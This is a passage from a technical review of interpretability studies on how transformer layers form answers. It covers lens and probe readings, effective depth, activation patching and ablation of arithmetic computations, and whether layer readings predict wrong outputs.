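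### Readable before usable

*From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests, on the same hidden state, whether an answer is readable and whether the remaining layers can use it. A lens or a probe cannot show whether those layers can use it. The study used 24,300 short Python programs, each with a single-digit result, and 16 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. One program starts with a = 3 and b = 4 and repeats "a, b = b, a + 1" four times, which leaves a equal to 5. The prompt ends with a comment that asks for the value of a.

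At each layer, Chen and colleagues read the state at the last position in two ways. The first is a linear probe that classifies the state by digit, with an eleventh class for states with no readable digit. For the second, they copy the state into a new prompt that contains the closing comment but not the program, run the remaining layers, and subtract the score each digit gets when the same prompt runs without the copied state. The answer is *available* from the first layer at which the probe is correct, and *ready* from the first layer at which both readings are correct. They call the interval between these two layers *brewing*.

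In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 28-layer code model, brewing lasted 10.7 layers on average, or about 38% of the model's layers. Across the 16 models, the average ranged from 24% to 42%. The addition results for Llama3-8B showed a similar gap between the probe and the logit lens.

But the definitions guarantee that the brewing phase never has a negative length, because an answer can't be ready until the probe is right. Random hits also make the phase longer. A probe that guessed one of ten digits at random at each layer would have about a 50% chance of being right at least once in the first seven layers, while two random guessers would both be right at a given layer only 1% of the time. Two useless readings could therefore produce a long brewing phase. Chen and colleagues report that their main findings hold when they require two or three correct layers in a row, which makes lucky hits much rarer.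 The usual order, in which the probe is right no later than the second reading, held in 74.2% of cases.

The method is more informative about errors. When the number of arithmetic steps rose from two to four, the share of programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved after reaching readiness fell from 42.6% to 12.6%. The share in which the answer was ready at some layer but the final output was wrong rose from 25.4% to 47.5%. Later layers seem to have overwritten a usable answer in these cases. With nested function calls, the success rate fell from 61.1% at one level to 2.5% at three, mostly because the share of programs that reached readiness at all fell from about 79% to 40%. When the researchers added the earlier ready state back at a later layer, they corrected an average of 47.8% of the errors that followed a ready answer, across the six kinds of program.

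### A peak before the last layers

Later layers also lose information in *The Generalization Ridge* (2025), in which Chang, Deng and Chen use neither a lens nor a probe. They estimate the mutual information between the hidden state at each layer and the embedding of the correct next token. The estimate depends on two tables of similarities between examples, A for the hidden states and B for the correct tokens:

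I = H(A) + H(B) − H(A ∘ B)

The symbol ∘ means multiplying the tables entry by entry, and H is an entropy calculated from a table's eigenvalues. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as commonsense questions and reasoning about family relations. The estimate rose through the early and middle layers, peaked in the upper-middle layers and then fell. The researchers call this peak the generalization ridge. They argue that the layers there hold the features that transfer best to new data, while later layers increasingly memorise the training data.

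Chang and colleagues' most detailed results come from an artificial task for GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. The model sees a sequence of numbers that increase by a constant step and wrap around at 13, mixed with random noise, and has to predict the next one. The unfamiliar test problems use a different wrap-around value. The researchers measured accuracy after each layer by stopping the model there and taking its prediction.

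| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy, familiar problems | Accuracy, unfamiliar problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.26 | 0% | 40.7% |
| 9 | 0.29 | 0.6% | 42.0% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 72.9% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.33 | 100% | 42.9% |
| 12 | 0.15 | 100% | 41.4% |

Accuracy on unfamiliar problems peaks at layer 10, before the final layer. It drops between layers 10 and 11, although the information estimate doesn't change there. Between layers 11 and 12, the estimate falls by more than half, but accuracy barely changes. The fall in information therefore can't explain the loss of accuracy. The results at layers 8 and 9 are also odd, because a general rule for continuing the sequence should work on familiar problems at least as well as on unfamiliar ones.

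The claim about late layers has better evidence. Chang and colleagues multiplied each layer's contribution to the residual stream by an adjustable number and trained only those numbers. The final layer's number was larger after training on familiar problems than after training on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that its contribution is specific to the training data.

Some models have no peak. When the researchers cut GPT-2 Small to 8 layers and fine-tuned it on family relations, the estimate rose through the last layer. A shallow peak appeared with 9 layers and a clear one with 12. The peak's position also varies with the task. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote news summaries without any fine-tuning, the peak was in the early-to-intermediate layers.

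### Whether later layers do new work

If the last layers add little information or even remove some, a model may not need all of its depth. Csordás and colleagues studied this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model, with ten random problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions. They first compared the size of what each layer adds with the size of the hidden state it adds to:

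relative contribution = ‖h(l) − h(l−1)‖ / ‖h(l−1)‖

This ratio dropped sharply near the middle of the stack and rose again only in the last few layers. In much of the first half, the additions pointed partly against the existing state, which suggests that layers were erasing information. At about the depth where the ratio dropped, they began to point partly along the existing state, which suggests that layers were strengthening features already there. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison can miss a new feature if the layer also erases or strengthens others.

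They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what later layers added. Skipping a layer in the first half changed these additions considerably. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers, but it still affected the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. When they skipped a layer only at earlier token positions, skipping one in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. The logit lens distribution also began to converge on the final output at about the midpoint.

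Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers mainly adjusts the probabilities for the current token and doesn't compute intermediate results that other layers build on. Part of the decline in layers' effect on later tokens is unavoidable. In an 80-layer model, later tokens can use a result from layer 70 in only 10 layers, but they can use a result from layer 10 in 70 layers. This can't account for a sharp drop in the middle, since 35 layers could still use a result from layer 45. Late layers do seem to contribute little to later tokens, but the current prediction gets worse without them.

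Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps that predict the states of a deeper Qwen model from those of a shallower one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model uses its extra layers to do the same computation in smaller steps. Ali and colleagues saw the same pattern in their entropy curves.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

Csordás and colleagues tested whether transformers use their later layers more for harder problems. They calculated a depth score, which is the average layer position weighted by how much each layer affects later tokens. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of competition maths problems or with the number of facts a model had to combine to answer a question.

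*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended the work to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It defined *effective depth* in three ways: the layer where the additions start to strengthen the existing state, the layer where the logit lens's KL divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the lens's top five tokens first overlap with the final top five by more than 30%. The models were tested on HellaSwag (continuing a text sensibly), GSM8K, and AIME24 (high-school contest problems). The table gives effective depth as a share of the 64 layers, first for Qwen2.5-32B and then for a version that DeepSeek trained to write long chains of thought.

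| Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of additions | 69% / 67% | 73% / 67% | 73% / 73% |
| KL divergence | 95% / 92% | 91% / 88% | 94% / 91% |
| Top-five overlap | 97% / 97% | 94% / 92% | 95% / 92% |

Neither harder problems nor training on long reasoning produced a consistent increase. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models do better because they reason over more tokens, not because they compute more deeply for each one. They also found that the ratio stays roughly constant as models grow, although it rises slightly on the logit lens measures.

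The location of the transition depends more on the measure than on the problem. Over a quarter of the layers come after the transition on the first measure, but almost none do on the other two. Hu and colleagues describe the logit lens measures as somewhat unstable. For the smallest reasoning model, for example, the KL measure put the transition at 75% of depth on HellaSwag, 7% on GSM8K and 89% on AIME24.

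Curth and colleagues argue that these tests would detect little adaptation even if it happened, because they average over every token in an answer. Most tokens in the solution to a contest problem are ordinary words and symbols that are no harder to predict than those in an easy solution. They therefore used problems with a one-word answer and a controlled number of steps. Each story lists family relations, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and ends with an incomplete sentence about how two people are related. A two-hop problem requires combining two relations. Curth and colleagues generated 100 stories for each length from two to ten hops and read the last position with the logit lens in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models with up to 14 billion parameters.

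In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every story length. In several of the largest, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. The researchers also changed one relation in a story and then restored the original hidden state at a single layer and position. In longer stories, information about the changed relation generally moved to other positions at earlier layers. Stories with more hops also contain more text, so part of this difference may come from the length of the story rather than the reasoning.

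The clearest signs of adaptation appeared when Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia on 1,000 stories. When they updated every weight, the answers to harder stories became readable in later layers, most clearly in the larger models. Models trained this way lost their general language ability and did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops, longer than any in training. When the researchers trained only small additions to the attention weights, the models solved stories of every length at similar depths, kept their language ability and handled the longer stories. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully trained models may have used all their layers on the training stories and had none left for longer ones.

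On balance, transformers can learn to use more layers for harder problems, but ordinary training seems to produce this only weakly. Csordás and Hu's negative results are good evidence about the average token in a long answer, but weaker evidence about the few tokens that require working something out.

### What the studies mean by a stage

The word "stage" refers to a different measurement in almost every study.

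| Study | What marks a boundary | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Yan | A probe or the logit lens first reads a value well | From about layer 10 to layer 29 of 32, in order |
| Lombardo and colleagues | The tuned lens's matrices start or stop changing between layers | After 20% and 79% of the stack |
| Gupta and colleagues | The valid options fill the top ranks of the tuned lens | Usually within the first half |
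| Ali and colleagues | Logit lens entropy starts to rise or fall | Differs by model family |
| Chen and colleagues | The probe, and then the remaining layers, get the answer right | 24–42% of the stack apart |
| Chang and colleagues | Estimated information peaks | Before the last layers, if there are enough layers |
| Csordás and colleagues | Layers contribute less and start to strengthen the state | Near the middle |
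| Curth and colleagues | The logit lens gives high probability to family relations | About two-thirds of the way up |

The best-supported common finding is that models in the same family change in similar ways at the same relative depth. Ali and colleagues found this with entropy, Csordás and colleagues with linear maps, and Hu and colleagues with the direction of each layer's additions. These methods have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to produce the same pattern by accident.

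Several studies also find that the output becomes easier to read after a layer between the middle of the stack and two-thirds of the way up. The layer depends on the model family and the lens. Curth and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 becomes readable later than any other family they tested, which may explain why Hu and colleagues' logit lens measures put Qwen2.5's transition so near the top. Because the architectures are similar, Curth and colleagues suspect that differences in training determine how early the states line up with the unembedding. If so, a late transition on the logit lens could reflect when the states line up with the unembedding rather than when the model computes its output.

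*Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) points out that high probe accuracy is often too easy to achieve. This makes it less surprising that a probe finds an answer before the logit lens does. Chen and colleagues' second reading is stronger evidence of a real delay because it relies on the model's own layers.

In most of these studies, the last few layers behave differently from those just below them, but the name "residual sharpening" does not fit the difference. In almost all of Curth and colleagues' models, the prediction became less sharp at the very end, as the probability of family words fell and entropy rose. In Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy on ten-hop stories reached up to 50% at intermediate layers but dropped to 10% at the last one, where the top token was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect that this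 model expected a different prompt format. Some late changes may therefore affect how an answer is presented rather than what the answer is.

The studies that compare several models mostly separate gathering information from settling on an output. That division is compatible with almost any order of steps in between, so none of these shared patterns supports the order that Yan reported, with sums and carries before digits.

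## Testing by intervention whether a stage is used

A probe can read the carries of an addition almost perfectly at layer 19 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but Yan's probes couldn't show that the model uses them. To find out, a researcher has to change the carry inside the model and see whether the answer changes with it. If the model uses the carry at layer 19, switching it on there should change an answer of 376 to 386. Three kinds of intervention are common.

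| Intervention | What the researcher does | Supports a stage at layer l | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Copies a hidden state from one run into another after layer l | The output changes exactly as the copied information predicts | The output stays the same or changes in some other way |
| Ablation | Replaces a state or a layer's output with zeros or an average, or skips the layer | The task fails, while similar tasks that don't need the information still work | The task still works, or everything fails |
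| Attention blocking | Stops the model from reading chosen tokens from layer l onwards | The task fails if blocking starts before l and works if it starts after l | Every step of the task recovers at the same layer |

A negative result doesn't settle the matter, since the model may hold the information in more than one place. Positive results can mislead too.

### Patching one carry

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend choosing two prompts that differ only in what the researcher wants to trace. This pair differs in one carry:

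- Target: "Calculate: 234+142 = ", with the answer 376
- Source: "Calculate: 238+148 = ", with the answer 386

The ones digits add up to 6 in the target and 16 in the source, so both answers end in 6 but only the source has a carry. The tens and hundreds digits of the operands are the same in both prompts.

1. Run the source prompt and save the hidden state at the last position after layer 19.
2. Run the target prompt, and after layer 19 overwrite the state at the last position with the saved one.
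3. Let layers 20 to 32 run normally and record the logits of "386" and "376".
4. Repeat with other layers, other positions and many other pairs.

The usual measure is the difference between the two logits, D = z(386) − z(376), rescaled so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that the target run now behaves like the source run:

score = (D_patched − D_target) / (D_source − D_target)

Suppose D is −6 in the normal target run, 6 in the source run and 3 after the patch. The score is then 9/12, or 0.75. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences to accuracy because the differences also show partial effects. But a patch that damages the state could make both answers equally unlikely, which would give a D of 0 and a misleading score of 0.5. Each logit is therefore worth checking separately, as is whether the model outputs 386.

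The direction of copying also matters. Copying a state from a run that shows some behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether the state is enough to produce the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the behaviour depends on the state. If the model needs two attention heads together, copying one head's output in the first direction has no effect, but copying it in the second removes the behaviour. If either head is enough by itself, the first copy produces the behaviour and the second changes nothing.

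Even a score of 1 wouldn't prove that the patch transferred a carry. The source also has a different tens digit and a different answer, and copying either would also produce 386. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports this problem in a test of the ones carry in Llama. The apparent carry was probably the tens digit of the output, because the two always changed together in the test prompts. A second source, 518+328 = 846, separates the possibilities because it also has a carry and an answer ending in 6, but its tens digit is 4.

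| What the patch transfers | Output for 234+142 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 376 |
| The carry | 386 |
| The tens digit | 346 |
| The whole answer | 846 |

Copying the entire last-position state after the last layer always gives 846, because that state alone determines the output. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) treats this patch as a sanity check rather than evidence. To isolate the carry, the researcher must copy only part of the state, or a state from earlier in the computation.

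Researchers have done this successfully in small models trained on arithmetic. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports that swapping only the deciding carry changed exactly the affected digit, while control swaps didn't. In the multiplication model of *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, patching produced the digit implied by the new carry in 85–95% of examples when each source matched its target. When the patch instead used the average state of an unmatched group, the rate was about 10%, because the patch also changed other parts of the calculation.

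Attempts on language models with broader training have gone less well. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), carries were decodable, but patching did not produce the complete expected answer for any of 64 controlled pairs. A method that learns which part of a state to swap also failed to give reliable control. The paper acknowledges that the interventions may have been in the wrong place, or that the models may not represent carries in the assumed form. None of these studies shows that Llama 3 uses the carry a probe can read at layer 19.

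### States that the model never produces

Copying only part of a state can create a combination that never occurs in normal use. Suppose a model's real states all lie within a distance of 1 from the origin in two dimensions. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both allowed, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that this eventually happens for almost any shape of distribution with enough patched pairs. They also found that three common intervention methods shifted states away from real ones.

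The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. But it can activate pathways that normal inputs leave inactive, and these may produce the output the researcher predicted.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how patching can change the output through directions the model doesn't use for the task. The patched direction may be a mixture of two unrelated directions, one whose value differs between the two prompts but has no effect on the output, and another whose value affects the output but normally stays constant. Patching along the mixture uses the difference in the first to change the value of the second, which changes the output. Copying a whole state avoids this illusion, but the model still has to combine the copied state with states from a different prompt.

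### Removing states and layers

The simplest ablation replaces the output of part of the model with zeros. Zero is an arbitrary value, so Heimersheim and Nanda consider it slightly better to use the average output over many prompts. Skipping a layer means setting h(l) = h(l−1), which removes everything that layer l adds. None of these changes targets a particular piece of information, so if skipping layer 19 makes the model fail at addition, the layer may handle carries, or it may do something that every task needs.

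Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after one attention layer was ablated, another layer compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that this compensation restores about 70% of the original contribution. A layer that added 2 to the correct logit would then seem to have added only 0.6.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes that this is purely an emergency repair. In the cases it examined, some components already counteracted the component chosen for ablation before the model was modified. Ablating that component changes the strength of their opposing output, which then looks like a repair. Either way, the measured drop isn't the same as the component's normal contribution.

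The result also depends on the token position. Csordás and colleagues replaced the state of one token at one layer with an uninformative average and measured the effect on the answer. In an arithmetic prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, every token's state affected the answer until about the middle layer, but had very little effect after that. Erasing the operands only at layer 25 would have almost no effect, even though the model needs them, because their information has moved to another position by then.

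### When the numbers reach the last position

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, located this movement more precisely in Llama-3-8B, using problems such as 42+20−15. They first prevented tokens from exchanging information in the early layers by replacing each token's state with its average over many problems that had the same token in that position. The average for "42" keeps the number 42 and the general form of the problem, but no information about the other numbers.

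They then blocked attention so that only the last position could read the others, and only for a few layers. They measured the restricted model's *faithfulness*, the share of problems it got right among those the full model solved. On sums of three numbers, faithfulness stayed at 99.5% when the tokens exchanged no information in the first fifteen layers and the last position read the others only in layers 16 and 17 (counting from 1). In the otherwise unmodified model, blocking the last position's attention in layer 16 alone caused a large drop in performance on every arithmetic task.

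This is good evidence that the last position collects the numbers in one stage and computes the answer in a later one. It counts against the model adding the first two numbers at an earlier position and passing on the result. The attention heads also support this interpretation. The researchers could remove 59 of the 64 heads in the two layers and keep 95.5% accuracy on three-number sums, and three of the important heads each attended mainly to a different operand.

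But the result depended heavily on how they removed the early information. None of the four other methods they tried, which included copying the bare embeddings upwards and averaging over random tokens, gave a faithfulness above zero. If they had tried only these four, they would have concluded that the model needs the early exchange of information.

The stages also don't apply to every prompt. The restricted model solved "The sum of A and B is" perfectly, but scored 0.5% on a word problem about cookies and 0.1% on the same addition in a line of Python. For these prompts, information probably needs to pass between tokens earlier to establish what the calculation is.

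### How Llama 3 finishes a sum

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) used patching to study the same transition in three-digit addition. The model was the base version of Llama-3-8B, not the chat version used in the earlier probing study. Every answer was a number between 200 and 999, represented as a single token, and the model got about 99% right without intervention.

Yan paired problems with different sums and copied states from one to the other at each layer. Each patch replaced either only the last position or all positions except the last. A patch succeeded only if the model then gave the exact sum of the source problem.

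| Patch after layer | Last position only | All other positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | 0% | about 99% |
| 17–32 | 100% | about 0% |

In a second experiment, Yan zeroed the output of every attention layer from a chosen layer to the top. Accuracy fell to about 0% when the zeroing started at layer 17, but stayed above 99.9% when it started at layer 18. The two experiments are consistent if attention in layer 17 delivers the last information that the final position needs. In places, however, Yan writes that attention is already unnecessary from layer 17. The layer numbering also differs between the main text and the appendix, so the boundary could be off by one.

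The switch is surprisingly sharp. Mamidanna and colleagues found that the numbers arrive over two layers. If so, a patch between those layers should mix the two problems and produce neither sum. The studies agree on roughly where the switch happens, but probably not on how abrupt it is.

Patching the last position's state after layer 17 transfers the source's answer, but this doesn't mean that the model has finished adding by then. The state might contain only the two operands, and the output would be the same if later feed-forward layers did the addition.

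Yan then tried to change single digits of the answer. For each digit value, Yan averaged the last-position states of problems with that value, subtracted the average for the other values, and scaled the result to length 1. The edit removes the direction for the old digit and adds the direction for the new one:

h′ = h − β · u(old) + α · u(new)

For a sum of 423, removing the direction for a tens digit of 2 and adding the direction for 5 should give 453. The edit counted as successful only if every digit was right.

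These edits worked when Yan learned the directions from problems with the same hundreds digit, but mostly failed when the hundreds digit was different. The directions also grew less alike with depth. For one set of directions representing the sum of the ones digits in problems with different tens digits, the average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles) fell from 0.94 at layer 17 to 0.41 at layer 28. After a suitable rotation, the similarity was at least 0.99 at every layer from 17 to 28. Rotated directions worked almost as well for editing as those learned in the right context, though random rotations didn't work.

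The recovery after rotation is limited evidence because Yan fitted each rotation to the directions in the new context. A rotated direction with a similarity of 0.99 to the correct one should have much the same effect. Leaving out the digit to be edited when fitting the rotation would be a stronger test. The edits are more informative because they show that later layers respond to digit information in the last position. They also worked well with two rewordings of the prompt, but not with a third.

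The study therefore supports two parts of a staged account of arithmetic. The model first brings information to the last position, and later layers turn the state there into an answer, using directions that correspond to digits. Yan tested some of the edits at layers 24 to 26, before layer 28, where the earlier digit probes levelled off. This is another reason to doubt that the digits form as late as those probes suggested. The study doesn't support the claim that sums, carries and digits form in that order, and Yan acknowledges that it doesn't explain how the model computes carries.

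### Two-step tasks

In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for an order of steps in tasks other than arithmetic. They built 15 tasks that each combine two simple operations. In one, the model must find the opposite of a word and capitalise it, so "fast" becomes "Slow". Others ask for the first letter of the last item in a list, or the country of a landmark in French. The prompt gives five examples with only the final answers, then a new question. The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

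They claim that models learn the two operations from the examples at different depths, and that models carry them out one after the other across layers. The evidence for the first claim comes from interventions, while the evidence for the second comes only from decoding with the logit lens.

To test the first claim, they blocked attention to the examples from layer l upwards. Blocking from the first layer prevents the model from learning the task, while blocking only the last layers should do no harm. If the model learns both operations at once, its answers should change directly from useless to correct as blocking starts later. Instead, there was often a range of starting layers in between where the model gave an intermediate answer such as "slow". Accuracy on the intermediate answer then fell as accuracy on the final answer rose, so the two curves cross in an X shape on a graph.

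This shows that the model needs access to the examples for longer to learn the full task than to learn part of it. It doesn't necessarily show that the model learns in two separate steps. A model with incomplete information about the task might give "slow" because lower case is the more common form. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose pairs of clearly different operations, which makes the pattern easier to see.

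Their second intervention, *cross-task patching*, tests whether the learned operations exist as reusable vectors. They averaged the last-position state over 100 prompts for a two-step task and copied it into prompts for one of the operations, without any examples. They then measured how much of the benefit of examples the patch recovered:

strength = (patched accuracy − accuracy without examples) / (accuracy with examples − accuracy without examples)

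The patched accuracy comes from the best layer. On six selected tasks, the average strength in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.66. Averaging the published values for all 15 tasks gives 0.60 for the same model and 0.48 for Mistral-7B. Strength can also differ widely within a task. When the task was to name a landmark's country in French, the patch recovered 93% of the benefit for finding the country but only 2% for translating into French. In five of the 15 tasks, one of the two operations had a strength below 0.1 in Llama-3.1-8B. The evidence for two reusable vectors is therefore good for some tasks and almost absent for others. Patching also gives little evidence about their order, since the published strengths don't show which layer worked best.

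For the second claim, the researchers used the logit lens to rank the intermediate and final answers at each layer. When the task was to name a country's capital in lower case, the capitalized form, such as "Paris", peaked in the middle layers, and "paris" overtook it later. This is consistent with the model retrieving the capital and then changing its case. But "Paris" is also much more common than "paris", so the lens might rank it higher before the model has selected a form. The researchers could test this by replacing "Paris" with "Rome" in the middle layers. If the model then answered "rome", that would show that the second step uses the result of the first.

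The researchers also applied attention blocking to 69 prompts from TRACE, a collection of complex instructions. This time they blocked only the constraints, such as a required format or tone, and another language model scored Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers from 0 to 10. Compliance with format constraints rose sharply when blocking started between layers 17 and 20, while compliance with tone and content constraints rose more gradually. This extends the first claim to more realistic prompts, but the gradual curves don't mark a clear stage.

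### When the next layer takes it back

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that a layer often removes part of what the previous layer added, whereas the experiments so far treat that addition as something later layers can build on. They measured the cosine similarity between the contributions of different layers over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Layers further apart didn't show this negative similarity. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and absent in GPT-2 and Phi.

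If two contributions have the same length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second layer cancels a fifth of the first layer's contribution. Most of a typical contribution therefore survives, and the paper's title overstates the effect. The pattern began to appear only about a fifth of the way through the training of OLMo 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, so it isn't built into the architecture.

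To test whether the second layer responds to the first, the researchers multiplied the first layer's contribution by values from 0 to 2. As the contribution grew, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and the relationship was nearly linear. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes added something similar back, especially near the bottom of the stack. Measuring a layer's normal effect by skipping it can therefore understate that effect, although the researchers note that removing or doubling a contribution puts the model in an unusual state.

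The correction is also selective. Patrawala and colleagues took the fifty strongest directions in the first layer's contribution, which together accounted for a little over 15% of its variance, and calculated how the next layer responds to a small push in each. They found two main groups of directions. The next layer cancelled the push almost completely in one group and increased it by about half in the other. They suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer uses more context to remove the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. They didn't test this explanation directly.

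A single layer's contribution can be a poor guide to its lasting effect. Suppose layer 12 adds 2 to the logit of "Rome" and layer 13 subtracts 1.5. Direct logit attribution would give layer 12 a large share of the answer, but the two layers together add only 0.5. Similarly, a probe may detect information after layer 12 that layer 13 then removes. It is safer to consider neighbouring layers together, and to check that a reading lasts for several layers before treating it as a stage.

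## Predicting from layer readings whether an output is right

A layer reading can be used to predict errors even if no later layer uses it. If wrong answers usually come with high entropy at layer 20, a classifier can flag them whether or not the entropy causes the errors. The interventions in the previous section therefore matter less here than whether layer readings improve on predictions made from the model's output probabilities alone, which are much easier to collect.

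### From trajectories to a score

The three-token model in the section on lenses output token A at its third and last layer. A predictor would turn the readings from its three layers into a row of numbers containing the settling layer and, for each layer, the entropy and the rank of A. The row could also include the surprisal of A (−log₂ of its probability), which is 1.46, 1.18 and 0.18 bits at the three layers.

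Rank and surprisal require a target token. During generation, the only candidate is the token the model has just chosen, so even the layer-1 values can't be computed until the last layer has run. Entropy doesn't require a target, so it can be computed for each layer as soon as that layer has run.

The settling layer depends on the type of word as well as on the model's certainty. *LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project at the University at Buffalo, reports that in Qwen3-0.6B, a small 28-layer model, conjunctions settled at layer 22 on average and proper nouns at layer 28. Late settling may therefore indicate a name rather than a mistake.

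An answer usually has many tokens, but most classifiers need a fixed number of inputs, so researchers pool the readings. They can use only the first token's reading, average over all tokens, take the highest value, or count the tokens above a threshold. An average can hide a single uncertain token. If nineteen tokens have an entropy of 0.2 bits and one has 4.2, the mean is 0.4 bits, the same as for an answer with 0.4 bits at every token. The maximum separates these two answers, but it also tends to rise with length, since a longer answer has more chances to contain an uncertain token.

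A classifier then learns from answers labeled right or wrong. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

### What a predictor has to beat

The simplest alternative to layer readings is the probability that the model gave its own tokens, usually averaged as (1/T) Σ log p(y(t)) over the T tokens of the answer. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) compared this with features based on how often the words of a question or answer appear in training data. Token log-probability was the best single predictor of hallucination on all three datasets. The average entropy of the output distribution and the length of the answer are other alternatives that take little compute.

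A predictor can score well just by recognizing which questions are easy, and this is easy to overlook. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, getting nine right on the easy one and three right on the hard one. A predictor gives all answers to the easy question one score and all answers to the hard question a lower one. The 12 right and 8 wrong answers form 96 pairs, of which the predictor ranks 63 correctly, ties 30 and gets 3 wrong. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is (63 + 15) / 96, or 0.81, yet it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Comparing it with a classifier trained on the question text alone would reveal this, as would computing AUROC separately within each question.

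### LLM Microscope

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested lens features on six chat models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, using trivia questions with short free-form answers from TriviaQA and multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. For TriviaQA, they kept 6,557 examples, used 80% for training, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was correct. For MMLU, they trained on 14,042 questions and tested on 1,531.

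They recorded seven numbers at each layer: the entropy, the rank and surprisal of the output token, and whether that token was among the most likely tokens that together make up 50%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the probability. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on the numbers from all layers at once. They compared it with a forest trained on the hidden state at the best single layer, and with asking the model for its confidence from 0 to 100, either before or after it answered. The table shows AUROC, and for the model's stated confidence it uses whichever of the two prompts did better.

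| Model | TriviaQA: logit lens | TriviaQA: hidden state | TriviaQA: prompt | MMLU: logit lens | MMLU: hidden state | MMLU: prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.790 | 0.647 | 0.783 | 0.798 | 0.740 | 0.590 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.847 | 0.631 | 0.582 | 0.771 | 0.684 | 0.538 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.835 | 0.647 | 0.542 | 0.767 | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.747 | 0.616 | 0.742 | 0.843 | 0.736 | 0.557 |
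| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.826 | 0.774 | 0.736 | 0.939 | 0.728 | 0.562 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.812 | 0.735 | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.733 | 0.629 |

The lens features had the highest AUROC in eleven of the twelve comparisons, but on TriviaQA their lead over the better prompt was negligible for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Tuned-lens features, available only for the three Llama models, did about as well as logit-lens features or slightly worse. The hidden states came fairly close to the lens features in accuracy, but trailed them in AUROC by as much as 0.22 on TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues' description of the hidden states as nearly as good as the lens features therefore fits only the accuracy results.

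Accuracy also makes the classifier look better than it is when most answers are right. For Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA, it judged 77.4% of answers correctly, but predicting "right" every time would have scored 73.5%. The 0.939 for Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU is somewhat suspect because it is far above every other result. One possible cause is that automatic marking counted answers in the wrong format as errors, and a classifier could easily recognise those answers.

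The researchers also trained one forest on the final layer's features and another on the features of all the other layers. Unlike the comparisons with prompting and majority-class guessing, this tests whether the earlier layers matter. The second forest had the higher AUROC for every model. This is the study's best evidence that the earlier layers add information, but it isn't conclusive, because the second forest had many times more features and its rank and surprisal values already refer to the token that the final layer chose. When a forest could use every layer, final-layer entropy and surprisal were its most important features. A fairer test would compare the final layer alone with all the layers together, including answer length in both.

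Liu and colleagues also tried to recognise misleading documents, which can cause errors. With a correct supporting document, Llama 3 8B got 88.8% of TriviaQA questions right, against 70.8% with none and 35.8% with a document in which another model had replaced the right answer with a wrong one. Their score combines two internal measures:

document score = use of the document − λ · use of stored knowledge

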